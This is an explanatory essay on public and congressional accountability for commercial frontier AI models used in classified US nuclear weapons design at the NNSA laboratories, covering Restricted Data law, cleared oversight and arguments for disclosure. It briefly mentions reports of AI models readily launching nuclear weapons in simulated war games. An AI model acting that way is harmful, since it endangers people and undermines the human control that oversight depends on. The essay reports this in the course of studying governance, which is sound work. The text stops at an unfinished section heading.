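# Public Accountability for Commercial AI in Classified Nuclear Weapons Work

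## Commercial AI models in the nuclear weapons laboratories, and who oversees them

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE), maintains and develops US nuclear warheads. Much of its scientific work happens at three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, which has its main sites in the same two states, engineers most of a weapon's other parts. All three rely heavily on simulation to judge whether an aging warhead would still work, which is one reason they have some of the world's fastest computers.

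The government owns these laboratories, but private companies run them. NNSA signs a management and operating contract for each one with a single company or a consortium. The contractor at Los Alamos is Triad National Security, LLC (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A physicist there who asks a commercial AI model about classified government information is therefore usually one company's employee using another company's product on a government computer.

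The commercial products used in the laboratories are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Each model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a user's text into an answer. Ordinary customers don't receive this file. They send questions over the internet to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can log the traffic, refuse some requests and quickly switch to a newer version. A classified laboratory computer is air-gapped, or not connected to the public internet, so the weights must be installed on the laboratory's own machine. Questions and answers then stay inside the laboratory, as does most of the evidence of how people use the model and how often it makes mistakes.

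OpenAI's models have run on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, since August 2025, when NNSA (2025) announced that they were working there. Researchers from all three laboratories share the machine. In 2026 the government said that a commercial frontier model had helped design a nuclear flight test vehicle. Almost all public information about such work is American, and it comes largely from the organizations involved. NNSA and Los Alamos have each described the Venado installation, as has OpenAI in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

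This section covers AI used in designing and maintaining warheads. AI used in decisions to launch them (early warning, targeting, launch orders) is a separate matter that belongs to the President and the military. Bad advice about an incoming attack could do harm in minutes, while bad advice to a designer ends up in a calculation, a drawing or a judgment about an aging part, where it may sit for years before it matters or anyone catches it. A promise to keep a human in charge of launch does not address errors in design or maintenance.

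### Restricted Data

Much of what a warhead designer would want to ask a model about is secret by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created the present category of Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Because the definition covers all such data, a new fact about a warhead is secret from the moment it exists, whoever or whatever produced it, without anyone having to decide that it is.

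Lawyers and historians call information "born secret" or "born classified" if it is classified from the moment it is created. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The project treated all atomic-energy information this way, and officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until near the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some of the information.

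DOE applies the act through a rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) (10 CFR Part 1045). The rule makes "born secret" a little less absolute than it sounds, because new information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until DOE's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. To keep it secret, the director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information and whether it would help an adversary, a terrorist or someone designing countermeasures to US weapons, and weighs these against the benefits of publication to public discussion, the economy and the running of government programs. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

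Few documents reach the director. Trained staff at the laboratories and agencies, called derivative classifiers, make the daily classification decisions by looking topics up in classification guides. Outsiders cannot check those guides, because agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know.

Part 1045 has no provision specific to AI, but its general terms cover what a model produces. Someone with the proper authority must review output from a classified computer unless it is a final product that has already been reviewed or a correctly marked working paper. A working paper can go without review for 180 days, as long as it stays with the group that made it and nobody files it permanently. A designer's running exchange with a model could plausibly remain an unreviewed working paper for as long as it exists. Anyone who later wanted to publish even an extract would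 first need someone to separate the classified material from the unclassified.

Most other American secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Under the order, an official must first determine that information needs protection, and that protection can end automatically on a set date or after a set event. If an agency denies a request for the information, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Restricted Data is protected without an official first making that determination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its protection never ends automatically, an authorized person has to act to remove it, and the panel has no say. If a document contains both kinds of secret, officials must delete the Restricted Data before the panel sees the rest. A president can rewrite an executive order alone, but changing the definition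 of Restricted Data takes an act of Congress.

The act also promotes openness. Its text in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* directs the government to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, to support "that free interchange of ideas and criticism" on which progress and public understanding depend. Congress also loosened the test for release. Under the original act of 1946, according to FAS's *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*, the government could release only what it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The 1954 wording requires only that there be no undue risk, which implies that some risk may be worth taking.

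Two further provisions of Part 1045 affect AI. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. A model's failure or careless use is therefore not in itself a reason for secrecy, though an account of it may still be secret if it reveals something about a weapon. The rule also lists subjects that officials should presume secret, such as detailed warhead designs and the weapons' vulnerability to sabotage, and subjects they should presume open, such as basic science and the bare fact that warheads have certain safety features. Neither list includes the laboratories' computing tools, so whether the public may learn what each model does, and in which weapons program, depends on guides that the public cannot read.

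The Code of Federal Regulations also allows classifiers to treat a combination of unclassified facts as classified if it reveals something the separate facts do not, or if it is a large compilation whose completeness adds enough value. This is the legal basis for the mosaic argument, the claim that an agency may have to withhold innocuous details because an adversary could assemble them. But under the same rule, when it is important to give the public as much information as possible, authors should put the classified material in a separate addendum.

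### Who may declassify it

Within DOE, only the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security can declassify Restricted Data. If the data relate mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and under the U.S. Code the President decides if the two departments cannot agree. DOE must keep all Restricted Data under continuous review, and it reviews its classification guides at least once every five years.

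A member of the public may propose that information be declassified. The Code of Federal Regulations requires only a letter describing the information, and giving a reason is optional. This right is limited because the proposer must describe something the government may never have admitted exists, and the rule sets no deadline for an answer. People who already have access to the information have a stronger right. They may formally challenge its classification, their agency must give a first response within 60 days, and they can take the challenge to the Office of Classification if the agency has not answered within 180 days.

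Anyone may also ask DOE to review a particular document for release, unless the document contains technical engineering, blueprints or design information on nuclear weapons and nothing classified under an executive order. This exclusion covers much of what warhead designers write. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) follow a separate process. If DOE refuses after a review, the appeal goes to the same director who holds the power to declassify. In some cases DOE may decline to say whether a document exists. Leaked information stays classified, and people with access may not confirm or correct what has been published.

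The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the armed services committees every two years on nuclear weapons information released by accident during the declassification of other records. It does not require a similar report on records that officials withheld unnecessarily.

The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would have put time limits on many DOE regulations, including Part 1045, which would have lapsed on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. DOE withdrew the measure on 9 July 2026 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to the law firm Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). A lapse would have removed the published procedures that govern the secrecy, including the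 public's right to propose declassification and the ban on classifying Restricted Data to hide mistakes. The information itself would have stayed secret, because the secrecy comes from the act.

### Who answers to whom

Accountability here means that someone must answer to a particular party for something definite, and faces a consequence if the answer is bad. It is separate from secrecy law, which determines who may know something. Triad answers to NNSA for how it runs Los Alamos, and NNSA can reduce its fee or give the contract to another company. NNSA answers to Congress, which can cut its budget or change its legal duties. A press release, even a true one, doesn't make an agency accountable, because the agency picks the topic, nobody has a right to ask a follow-up question, and the agency faces no consequence if it leaves out the important part.

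Several bodies outside the program can ask questions and see classified answers. These are the cleared overseers:

- The armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate, which the U.S. Code groups together as the congressional defense committees, write the laws that authorize NNSA's programs and provide the money.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress.
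- DOE's inspector general audits and investigates the department, including NNSA and its contractors, from within.
- Advisers with clearances, usually scientists, study technical questions when the government asks them to.

AI in the laboratories may be accountable to some groups and not others, since a committee that has received a secret briefing may be well informed while everyone else knows nothing. The public can request records under FOIA, read what the government chooses to publish, and vote. Congress can demand answers and attach consequences to them, though its members vary in how much they ask and how much technical help they have. Independent researchers, meaning scientists and analysts who work for neither the government nor the developers, want enough detail to test a claim, such as how often a model errs on a given kind of problem and how the error rate was measured. Officials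 have no obligation to provide this evidence, because researchers have the same legal standing as any other member of the public.

Each of them might learn about scope, incidents, and safeguards. Scope is what the models are used for and how widely, including which programs use them, how many users they have, and whether they summarize old reports or propose the shape of a component. Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as a false answer reaching a design review or a user seeing data without a need to know. Safeguards are protections such as testing before installation, human checks on the output, and limits on what a model may do by itself.

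Some of this information is riskier to disclose to outsiders than the rest. A count of users is hard to misuse. An incident report may be impossible to follow unless it names the part the model got wrong, and a full description of the safeguards could show an intruder which ones to avoid.

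## The case for leaving oversight to people with clearances

NNSA's leaders defend the present arrangement, in which only people cleared to see the classified work oversee AI in the weapons laboratories. Brandon Williams, the agency's administrator and a former submarine officer and congressman, made the public case for that work in September 2026. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) conceded that any mention of AI alongside nuclear weapons makes people "skittish", and cited reports of AI models that readily launched the weapons in simulated war games. He answered that only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons and that designing a warhead is a different activity. He wrote that AI in the nuclear weapons enterprise can "support, but never replace, the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers".

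Williams's defense also rests on where the model runs. The laboratories used a commercial model to help design Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle announced in 2026. They licensed the model with guardrails (limits on what a model will do) configured for national security work and loaded it onto air-gapped classified computers, where only the US government receives its output. Williams argued that a stranger who asks an AI model for a weapon design should not expect anything useful.

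Little of this bears on ordinary error in design work. Running a model on an air-gapped computer does not make its answers more accurate, and fewer people can notice its mistakes. The claim that AI only supports human experts is relevant to error, but whether it is true depends on how closely designers check the model's output.

Williams also argues for speed. He said at an industry event in June 2026 that the government can no longer "set the pace" in AI and that a five-to-seven-year procurement cycle would leave it behind (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, 2026). In a speech to a symposium on strategic weapons, he put NNSA's AI spending for the year at $600 million (*NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21*, 2026). He wants to field new weapons within five years instead of ten or more, because he sees a narrow window in which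 they could still influence adversaries' decisions. Anyone who shares that view will see staff hours spent on an additional public report as a loss to security, whatever the report contains.

### The view from Los Alamos

Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* and found the researchers "remarkably sanguine" about the existential risks people often raise when discussing AI. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, told him that outsiders "think we're building Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but said "that's not what's going on here at all". Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had no "p(doom)", slang for a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in global catastrophe, and didn't think he had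 ever discussed the subject with colleagues. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run a particle accelerator, called AI "just more math".

In a podcast that July, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating recalled that several people at the laboratory had given him the same assurance about Skynet, and that the staff resisted comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the AI office, told Vox it was a mistake to describe AI as a weapon. He preferred to think of today's research as following the Manhattan Project's model of giving scientists from many disciplines a shared goal. He also suggested that AI could help improve the weapons, for instance by leading to a high explosive that wouldn't go off if someone dropped it. The laboratory has used computing machines since 1943, when its physicists raced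 IBM punch-card equipment against people with desk calculators. If a frontier model is only the latest such machine, it is hard to see why it should need a new kind of overseer.

Keating's article is good evidence of how managers at Los Alamos think, but weaker evidence of what happens on the classified network. Most of the staff he quoted were senior, three of them came from the AI office, and officials wouldn't let him put a question to the model. Two of the remarks he reported also complicate Williams's defense, because a human check on a model requires people who could have done the work without it. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing, said he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Earl Lawrence, the AI office's chief scientist, said the laboratory would have to be intentional about training the next generation, since AI can now do much of the routine work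 that junior scientists used to learn from.

### Five steps from secrecy to cleared oversight

The wider argument has to be pieced together from Williams's speeches and written answers and from DOE's rules. Officials have stated some of its steps plainly, but others are reconstructions of what a defender would need to say.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can take back information about a warhead once it is public. A company that leaks a password can replace it the same day, but warheads change slowly. Williams told the symposium that the program to refurbish the B61-12 bomb began in 2008 and delivered its first production unit in 2021 and its last in 2024. An adversary who learned of a weakness in such a design could exploit it for decades. This step in the argument is a reconstruction, though it fits DOE's ban on confirming or correcting leaks, presumably because confirmation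 would give an adversary a certainty that no later denial could remove. The step is hard to dispute for design data, but it much less obviously covers a count of AI users or a report that a model misread an old test record.

A defender would also say that rivals could learn the laboratories' priorities and weaknesses from how staff use the models. If NNSA published AI use by program every month, and use by the people who study one warhead's explosives tripled in the spring, a foreign analyst would suspect either a fault or a new design. This argument, too, is a reconstruction. The nearest official statement is Williams's inclusion of "calculated ambiguity" in a list of six pillars of deterrence. He didn't define the phrase, and strategists mostly apply it to how the United States would respond to an attack, so it supports the argument only loosely. In the same speech he said that demonstrating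 competence in production is essential because it sends adversaries a signal, so NNSA evidently wants rivals to see some things clearly. Outsiders can't test how much a rival would learn from usage figures, since any evidence would be in intelligence files, but they can check whether officials release such figures themselves.

Secrecy on this scale is easier to accept if someone checks the work on the public's behalf. In *Advance Policy Questions for Brandon Williams*, written answers given before his confirmation in 2025, Williams promised the Senate Armed Services Committee briefings and records on request, and prompt notice of any significant problem with the safety, security or reliability of the stockpile. He also agreed to protect from retaliation employees and contractors who speak to the committee. Asked whether the laboratories and plants get the right amount of oversight from bodies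 including NNSA, DOE, GAO and Congress, he replied that existing systems already "provide a high level of oversight". Some of the reporting is public. Williams (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that NNSA had produced the first B61-13 bomb almost a year ahead of schedule. The developer provides a further check, since OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promised safety consultations from company researchers with clearances.

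Voters choose the members of those committees, and the members can see classified information that voters cannot. Hearings, statutes and audit reports can help show whether the members have asked about AI and whether auditors have examined it. However, the committees are promised prompt notice only of significant problems with the stockpile. If a model gave a designer a false answer and the designer caught it, the stockpile would have no such problem, and the committee might hear of the episode only if it asked. Evidence can't settle whether a secret answer to a committee also counts as an answer to the public, because that depends on what representation requires.

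Another safeguard is certification, the formal judgment that a weapon will work as required. Williams told the symposium that NNSA must design, build, flight test and certify new systems. In his answers to the Senate, he described a further check on weapons already in service. Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, assess the stockpile and decide whether anything in it calls for a return to underground explosive tests. A defender can infer that the design tool hardly matters, because a bad part should fail the same tests whether a person or an AI proposed it. That inference is a reconstruction, but it is sound for many parts, such as a bracket that would crack in a vibration test.

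The case for leaving oversight to people with clearances is weaker for the nuclear explosive itself. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories judge that part through simulation, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. AI is entering this work. Williams told the Senate that he would seek computers able to support "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" in the simulations that NNSA uses to evaluate performance, safety and reliability, and Grider told Vox he hoped the laboratory could "get out of the code business". If a model helps to design a component and also helps to write the code that checks it, the same mistake could appear in both and go undetected. The older tools have had problems too. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at the Hudson Institute*, Hruby said that NNSA had not properly maintained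 some of its tools for assessing aging while it put money into production facilities. Outsiders could in principle learn whether the certification rules address AI and whether the checks are independent of the models, even if the result for each weapon stays secret.

A defender might finish by arguing that public reporting would discourage staff from reporting errors. A physicist who pasted a model's wrong number into a calculation might tell a colleague and fix it, but never file a report that could end up in a newspaper. Managers would then know less than they do now. Neither Williams nor the Los Alamos staff makes this argument in their statements, so it is also a reconstruction. The closest is Williams's warning to the Senate that oversight must not result in "risk aversion", which is about people becoming too cautious to get work done, not hiding mistakes. Researchers can test the argument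 by comparing how often staff report errors when the reports are confidential and when they are public. The form of publication would also matter, since a yearly total would not identify anyone. Keeping the public out would not protect a physicist who mainly fears the operating contractor.

### The mosaic argument

The worry about usage patterns is an example of the mosaic argument, which David Pozen examined in a 2005 note in the *Yale Law Journal*. According to Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen treated it as a basic principle of intelligence gathering that scattered items of little use alone gain value once an analyst combines them. American analysts combine information about other countries this way, and WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* adds that other countries can do the same to the United States.

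In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an earlier version of DOE's classification rule presumed that the department's total stocks of special nuclear material were unclassified, provided that the totals did not reveal the size or details of the weapons stockpile. A total could reveal the stockpile's size because an analyst who knew how much plutonium was in the weapons, and roughly how much one warhead contained, could estimate the number of warheads by dividing the first figure by the second.

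In an AI version, a laboratory might publish the number of model users in each division, a budget document might show new money for testing one kind of detonator, and a job notice might list an opening for a specialist in aging explosives. Each item is unremarkable on its own, but a reader who had all three might suspect a problem with a particular weapon. An incident report that named the component would confirm it.

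Critics mostly accept the mosaic theory as a statement of fact. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called it uncontroversial in that sense but noted that people usually offer it as an argument, for example for withholding something. That argument has no natural limit, because any fact might combine with some other fact, and an official who invokes the danger may not be able to name the other fact without revealing it. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything an agency considers dangerous. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. According to Just Security, agencies have relied on it more often to resist FOIA requests since the attacks of September 2001.

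Defenders can reply that the government does not withhold every fact that could be combined with others. Under the 2014 rule, the time, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests were also presumed unclassified, as was information solely about public and worker health and safety. Officials had evidently reviewed whole categories of facts and decided that the risk of someone piecing them together was tolerable. They could do the same for facts about AI use, so the mosaic argument is a poor reason to refuse all disclosures in advance rather than examine each one.

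Critics also point out that the government releases pieces of the mosaic when it chooses. Williams has published the year's AI budget and named the two supercomputers that the laboratories used to design Aires Tide. ExecutiveGov listed plutonium aging among the subjects of research on Venado after the machine moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory has announced that the laboratories are using the models on Venado more, which reveals a usage pattern, though a very coarse one. If officials can safely announce that use is rising, they need a specific reason to withhold the underlying number.

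NNSA's best argument for letting cleared officials choose what to release is probably that they can see how pieces of information fit together and so can tell which are safe to publish. An outsider who demands a missing piece cannot know what it would reveal when combined with the rest. But these officials also have an interest in how the program looks. Williams told the symposium that winning public support for NNSA's mission "may be the most important thing we do", and an agency with that aim will publish its successes first. DOE's rule forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, but only someone with a clearance could tell whether a particular omission broke it.

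## The case for telling outsiders more

Critics of the present arrangement propose two reforms, and many support both. The first would keep secret information secret but strengthen the cleared overseers, giving auditors and congressional committees technical staff, standing access to the laboratories' AI systems and a duty to examine them. The second would have the government tell the public about the scope of the AI work, its incidents and its safeguards. The first reform alone would not satisfy people who want to know for themselves, because even a well-staffed committee might never report publicly.

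### An opaque model inside a secret program

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes probably the fullest argument for better overseers in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. A black box is a system that observers can't see into. National security work is one because classification keeps out the public and often Congress and the courts. An AI model is another because its users and even its programmers generally can't follow how it reached an answer. Even an overseer with access to a classified program can't see why its AI model produced a particular result.

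In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded the book, Deeks added that even the officials making the decisions can't fully understand how those decisions were made. She worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink in ordinary people, though she doesn't accuse the officials of bad faith. She thinks outsiders with different missions and ambitions help to counter these tendencies.

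In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks also described a problem of "double unaccountability." Secrecy already makes it hard to learn that an error happened and which office was responsible. With AI, even people who know about the error may disagree about who was responsible. Suppose a model gives a Los Alamos physicist the wrong strength for an alloy, and a component is built using that number. The fault might lie with the physicist who didn't check it, the operating contractor that wrote the rules for using the model, the NNSA officials who approved the installation or the developer that trained the model. Deeks pointed out that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents involving its self-driving cars. NNSA could also assign responsibility in advance, without revealing anything about a warhead.

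Her argument needs some adjusting to fit the weapons laboratories. Deeks writes mainly about military and intelligence operations, such as searching drone footage for targets, and her nuclear proposal, a ban on AI in command and control, does not concern warhead design. Secrecy is tighter at the laboratories than in most of her examples because of Restricted Data. The model's opacity matters little for a part that engineers can test until it breaks, but it matters more for the nuclear explosive and for a summary of old test records that the reader has no time to check against the originals.

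Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, raised a different doubt at a panel on the book. He asked whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Some Los Alamos staff take much the same view of their own work. Herbert Lin of Stanford also told Scientific American, in *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, that AI is "just another way of doing computers", though he warned that many people treat it as an oracle. If they are right, AI adds little to the problem, but the secrecy remains, and the case for better oversight would also extend to the laboratories' older simulation codes.

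### Overseers who understand what they see

Deeks would start with a framework statute for high-risk AI in national security, modeled on the covert action law, which requires presidents to report secret operations to Congress. If Congress couldn't agree on that, she would have it at least require regular reports. She also proposed a review process across agencies for high-risk tools, an expert board with access to classified information, and a joint committee on AI whose permanent staff would build expertise.

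Staff matter in this plan because access alone has not been enough. Deeks wrote that Congress has had persistent trouble understanding technically complex programs even after the executive branch let it see them. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, also interviewed many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". A committee member who learns that a model assists with "design optimization" may not know to ask whether the model also wrote the code that checks the design.

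Several groups have asked for something similar, mostly with the Pentagon in mind. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) listed regular reports to Congress on AI in classified systems among the demands. The advocacy group Common Cause made that demand and argued that "Congress cannot exercise oversight over what it cannot see or fully understand". The Institute for Law & AI would go further and require the executive branch to get Congress's approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk areas.

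Prior approval can miss new uses of a general-purpose model at a laboratory, because staff can give the model new tasks without installing anything. A committee might approve a model for summarizing old reports and never hear that designers had begun asking it for component shapes. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, discussed this kind of drift after bringing together more than 60 people from government, industry and research in February 2026. The policy options in its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) include fresh review and testing before a support tool is used for more sensitive decisions. They also include tests designed for nuclear uses that examine the human and the model together, and channels for government, developers, laboratories and outside experts to share incident reports.

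The Federation of American Scientists offered these options for discussion, and most of them concern AI in warning and command. Participants thought research and development might be among the less risky uses. The incident channels would be for trusted parties, so they are closer to better oversight by people with clearances than to public disclosure. Mingyan Liu made a similar proposal in the federation's later *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu criticized a classified government scheme for assessing AI models' cyber abilities because the director of one agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu would bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. The same idea could work for AI in warhead design, but the weapons laboratories are themselves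 federally funded research centers, so the assessors would have to come from elsewhere.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, supports reporting to Congress but doubts that Deeks's models will transfer easily. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) pointed out that laws on covert action and war powers are written for separate, reportable events. An AI system may run all day and produce thousands of answers. Congress would have to decide which count as reportable, and whether it wants an inventory of systems, case studies or simulations of how the systems work. Patel also asked whether members and their staffs could evaluate any of this material.

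Defenders can object that audits would take money and time, and Williams's belief in a narrow window for fielding new weapons strengthens that objection. The money is a small part of the problem, since ten technical specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or half a percent of the $600 million that Williams said NNSA spends on AI. People who understand both warheads and AI are harder to find, and designers would have to take time from their own work to explain calculations to auditors. Having to review every use of a model could therefore slow the work considerably, but an annual audit of a sample would take far less of the designers' time.

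The risk of leaks is a more serious objection to standing access. A designer normally sees only what the job requires, while an auditor with a full log of the questions put to the model could see problems from several weapons programs at once. A careless or disloyal auditor could therefore do more damage than any one designer. Having auditors review only samples, on the laboratory's own computers, would reduce the danger but miss some errors.

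### What the public would do with the information

The democratic argument for disclosure starts with taxpayers, who fund nuclear weapons and live with the consequences if the weapons are unreliable or unsafe. According to the Federation of American Scientists, operating, sustaining and modernizing US nuclear forces will cost nearly $1 trillion over a decade. That covers the whole arsenal, not just the laboratories. People near the laboratories and plants also face risks from explosives, radiation and waste.

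Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group based near Lawrence Livermore, has made the most specific demands about AI there. Its *Project Genesis at LLNL* responds to the Genesis Mission, the AI program that the White House launched in November 2025 and put DOE in charge of. Livermore announced in July 2026 that it would lead 10 of the program's first projects and take part in 19 others. The group wants DOE and the laboratory to disclose each project's scope, funding and location, the companies involved, and any connection to classified or nuclear weapons work. It also wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent checks of the results, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong.

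In the group's main example, a model summarizes a requirement in a safety document incorrectly, and a worker may then enter a hazardous area with the wrong protective equipment. The example supports disclosure because an account of the mistake might contain nothing about a warhead. However, the group's demands apply to Genesis as a whole, not specifically to the commercial models on classified machines.

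Two other watchdogs, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (NukeWatch) and the Los Alamos Study Group, do not appear to have published a position on commercial AI in the laboratories, though NukeWatch lists a lawsuit over NNSA's performance evaluations among its work. In June 2026 testimony on government AI more generally, Matthew Guariglia said that secrecy keeps both the public and lawmakers from knowing when generative models make mistakes (Guariglia, 2026).

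Tri-Valley CAREs credits public outcry and Congress with stopping the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a bomb Livermore was developing under President George W. Bush. People could oppose the bomb because they knew it existed and what it was for. To object to a laboratory's growing dependence on one AI company, they would need to know roughly how dependent it was, but not which component a model had helped to shape. The democratic argument therefore supports disclosing the broad scope of AI use much more strongly than it supports detailed incident reports.

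### Outsiders as a check on error

Researchers outside the program could also catch mistakes that insiders miss. Deeks argued that if only a small group of officials can judge an AI system, they may fall into groupthink about whether to use it. At a weapons laboratory, the people best placed to notice a flaw in the model work for the contractor that adopted it, the agency that promoted it or the company that sold it. Even if they are honest, they may share assumptions about when it is safe to rely on the model.

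Outside experts have corrected the government on a nuclear question before. In August 1997, instruments recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has a nuclear test site, and American officials suspected a secret test. University seismologists used open recordings to locate the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and judged it to be an earthquake. That November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. The seismologists could check the government's suspicion because they had the data, which outside experts would not get from a press release about an AI model's success.

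The aging of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, is closer to the laboratories' own work, but experts still disagree about it. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is hurrying to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. Outsiders can join that dispute because the government has published some findings on how plutonium ages. The equivalent for AI would be publishing error rates on unclassified problems similar to the classified ones, with enough detail for a researcher to repeat the test.

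### A supplier with something to sell

Commercial AI also brings into the program a supplier whose interests may differ from the government's. The Brennan Center warned in March 2026 that industry leaders have a growing role in the Pentagon's testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Something similar could happen at the weapons laboratories, where OpenAI has promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. The company's advice is valuable because it knows its models better than almost anyone at NNSA does. But turning down a use could lose the company business, and a serious failure at Los Alamos could put off its other customers.

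Private interests have long been part of the nuclear weapons program. But when physicists raced IBM's wartime machines against people with desk calculators, they could compare the answers. A frontier model's answer to an open-ended design question is much harder to check, and the model's developer can change the product with each new version.

Deeks's essay counted technology companies among the actors that might restrain the government. By September 2025 she was more pessimistic, because the companies seemed less interested in the ethics of their technology than when she began the book. Patel also doubted that firms pushing for national security AI would restrain the agencies buying it. If Deeks and Patel are right, somebody has to oversee the supplier too. Cleared auditors could do that only if they had the right to see the supplier's test results and its agreements with the laboratories.

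### Who checks the overseers

The choice between the two remedies depends on whether secret oversight can work when the public cannot check the overseers. Cleared accountability requires NNSA to answer to people who can see its secrets. Public accountability also requires that voters can tell whether those people asked questions, whether NNSA answered and whether anything changed. Without some public evidence, voters cannot distinguish a committee that investigates AI thoroughly from one that never raises the subject.

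Overseers depend on others for access, money and political support. This weakens the argument that stronger cleared oversight is enough because a legal duty to look and permanent staff would keep overseers active whatever voters knew. Patel noted Deeks's concern that Congress may have little interest in oversight while both parties see AI as the key to competition with China. Lederman argued at the panel that Trump administration officials who don't tell the president what he wants to hear risk losing their jobs, which weakens executive branch lawyers as a check.

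An overseer can gain by going public, as a dispute over nuclear safety shows. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, monitors safety at sites including the weapons laboratories. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, the board came to Livermore with the message that obstacles were preventing it from carrying out its mission. Tri-Valley CAREs' *What's New* adds that the visit included a public meeting and took place while the board was having trouble with access. Residents who heard this could take it to their representatives, which they could not have done if the board could complain only in classified letters.

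Outsiders can also prompt official auditors to act. Tri-Valley CAREs said in another edition of its news, *What's New*, that it had asked for a GAO report on how NNSA gives notice of rising costs, and that GAO produced one. The group's account alone doesn't show how much its request mattered. Still, the episode suggests how the two remedies could support each other, with outsiders spotting a question and cleared auditors pursuing it where outsiders can't go.

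Patel offered a precedent for releasing some of the results. Congress required the government to review whether it could release important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises certain kinds of spying in secret. The public learned from the opinions, even with parts blacked out, how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel expected that preparing fuller disclosures about AI would also strengthen internal overseers, since agencies would almost certainly have to involve them. The precedent is imperfect because officials can often separate the legal reasoning in a court opinion from operational detail, while an account of a design error may have no part they can separate in this way.

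The mosaic argument is the defenders' main reply on security, but it has little force against a bare statement that auditors examined the laboratories' AI and got the access they wanted. Politicization is a better objection to publishing incidents. Tri-Valley CAREs works to abolish nuclear weapons, and a defender can reasonably expect it to use any reported failure for that purpose. Its cofounder Marylia Kelley claimed in Physics Today's *Marylia Kelley, Lawrence Livermore watchdog* (2019) that even people who don't share her agenda think the group plays a vital role. NNSA also has a political interest because Williams wants to win public support for its mission. Both sides could easily misuse a report of 12 model errors in a year unless it also gave the number of answers that staff had checked, because 12 errors in 100 answers is a far higher error rate than 12 in 100,000.

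## What the government publishes, and what it leaves out

A defender of the present arrangement could point to what the government has already told the public. NNSA announced the installation on Venado, Los Alamos let a reporter tour its computing center, and visitors to the National Mall could see a test vehicle that AI had helped design. If this publicity already covers scope, incidents and safeguards, a new reporting duty would add little except paperwork.

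### From nuclear risk to warhead designs
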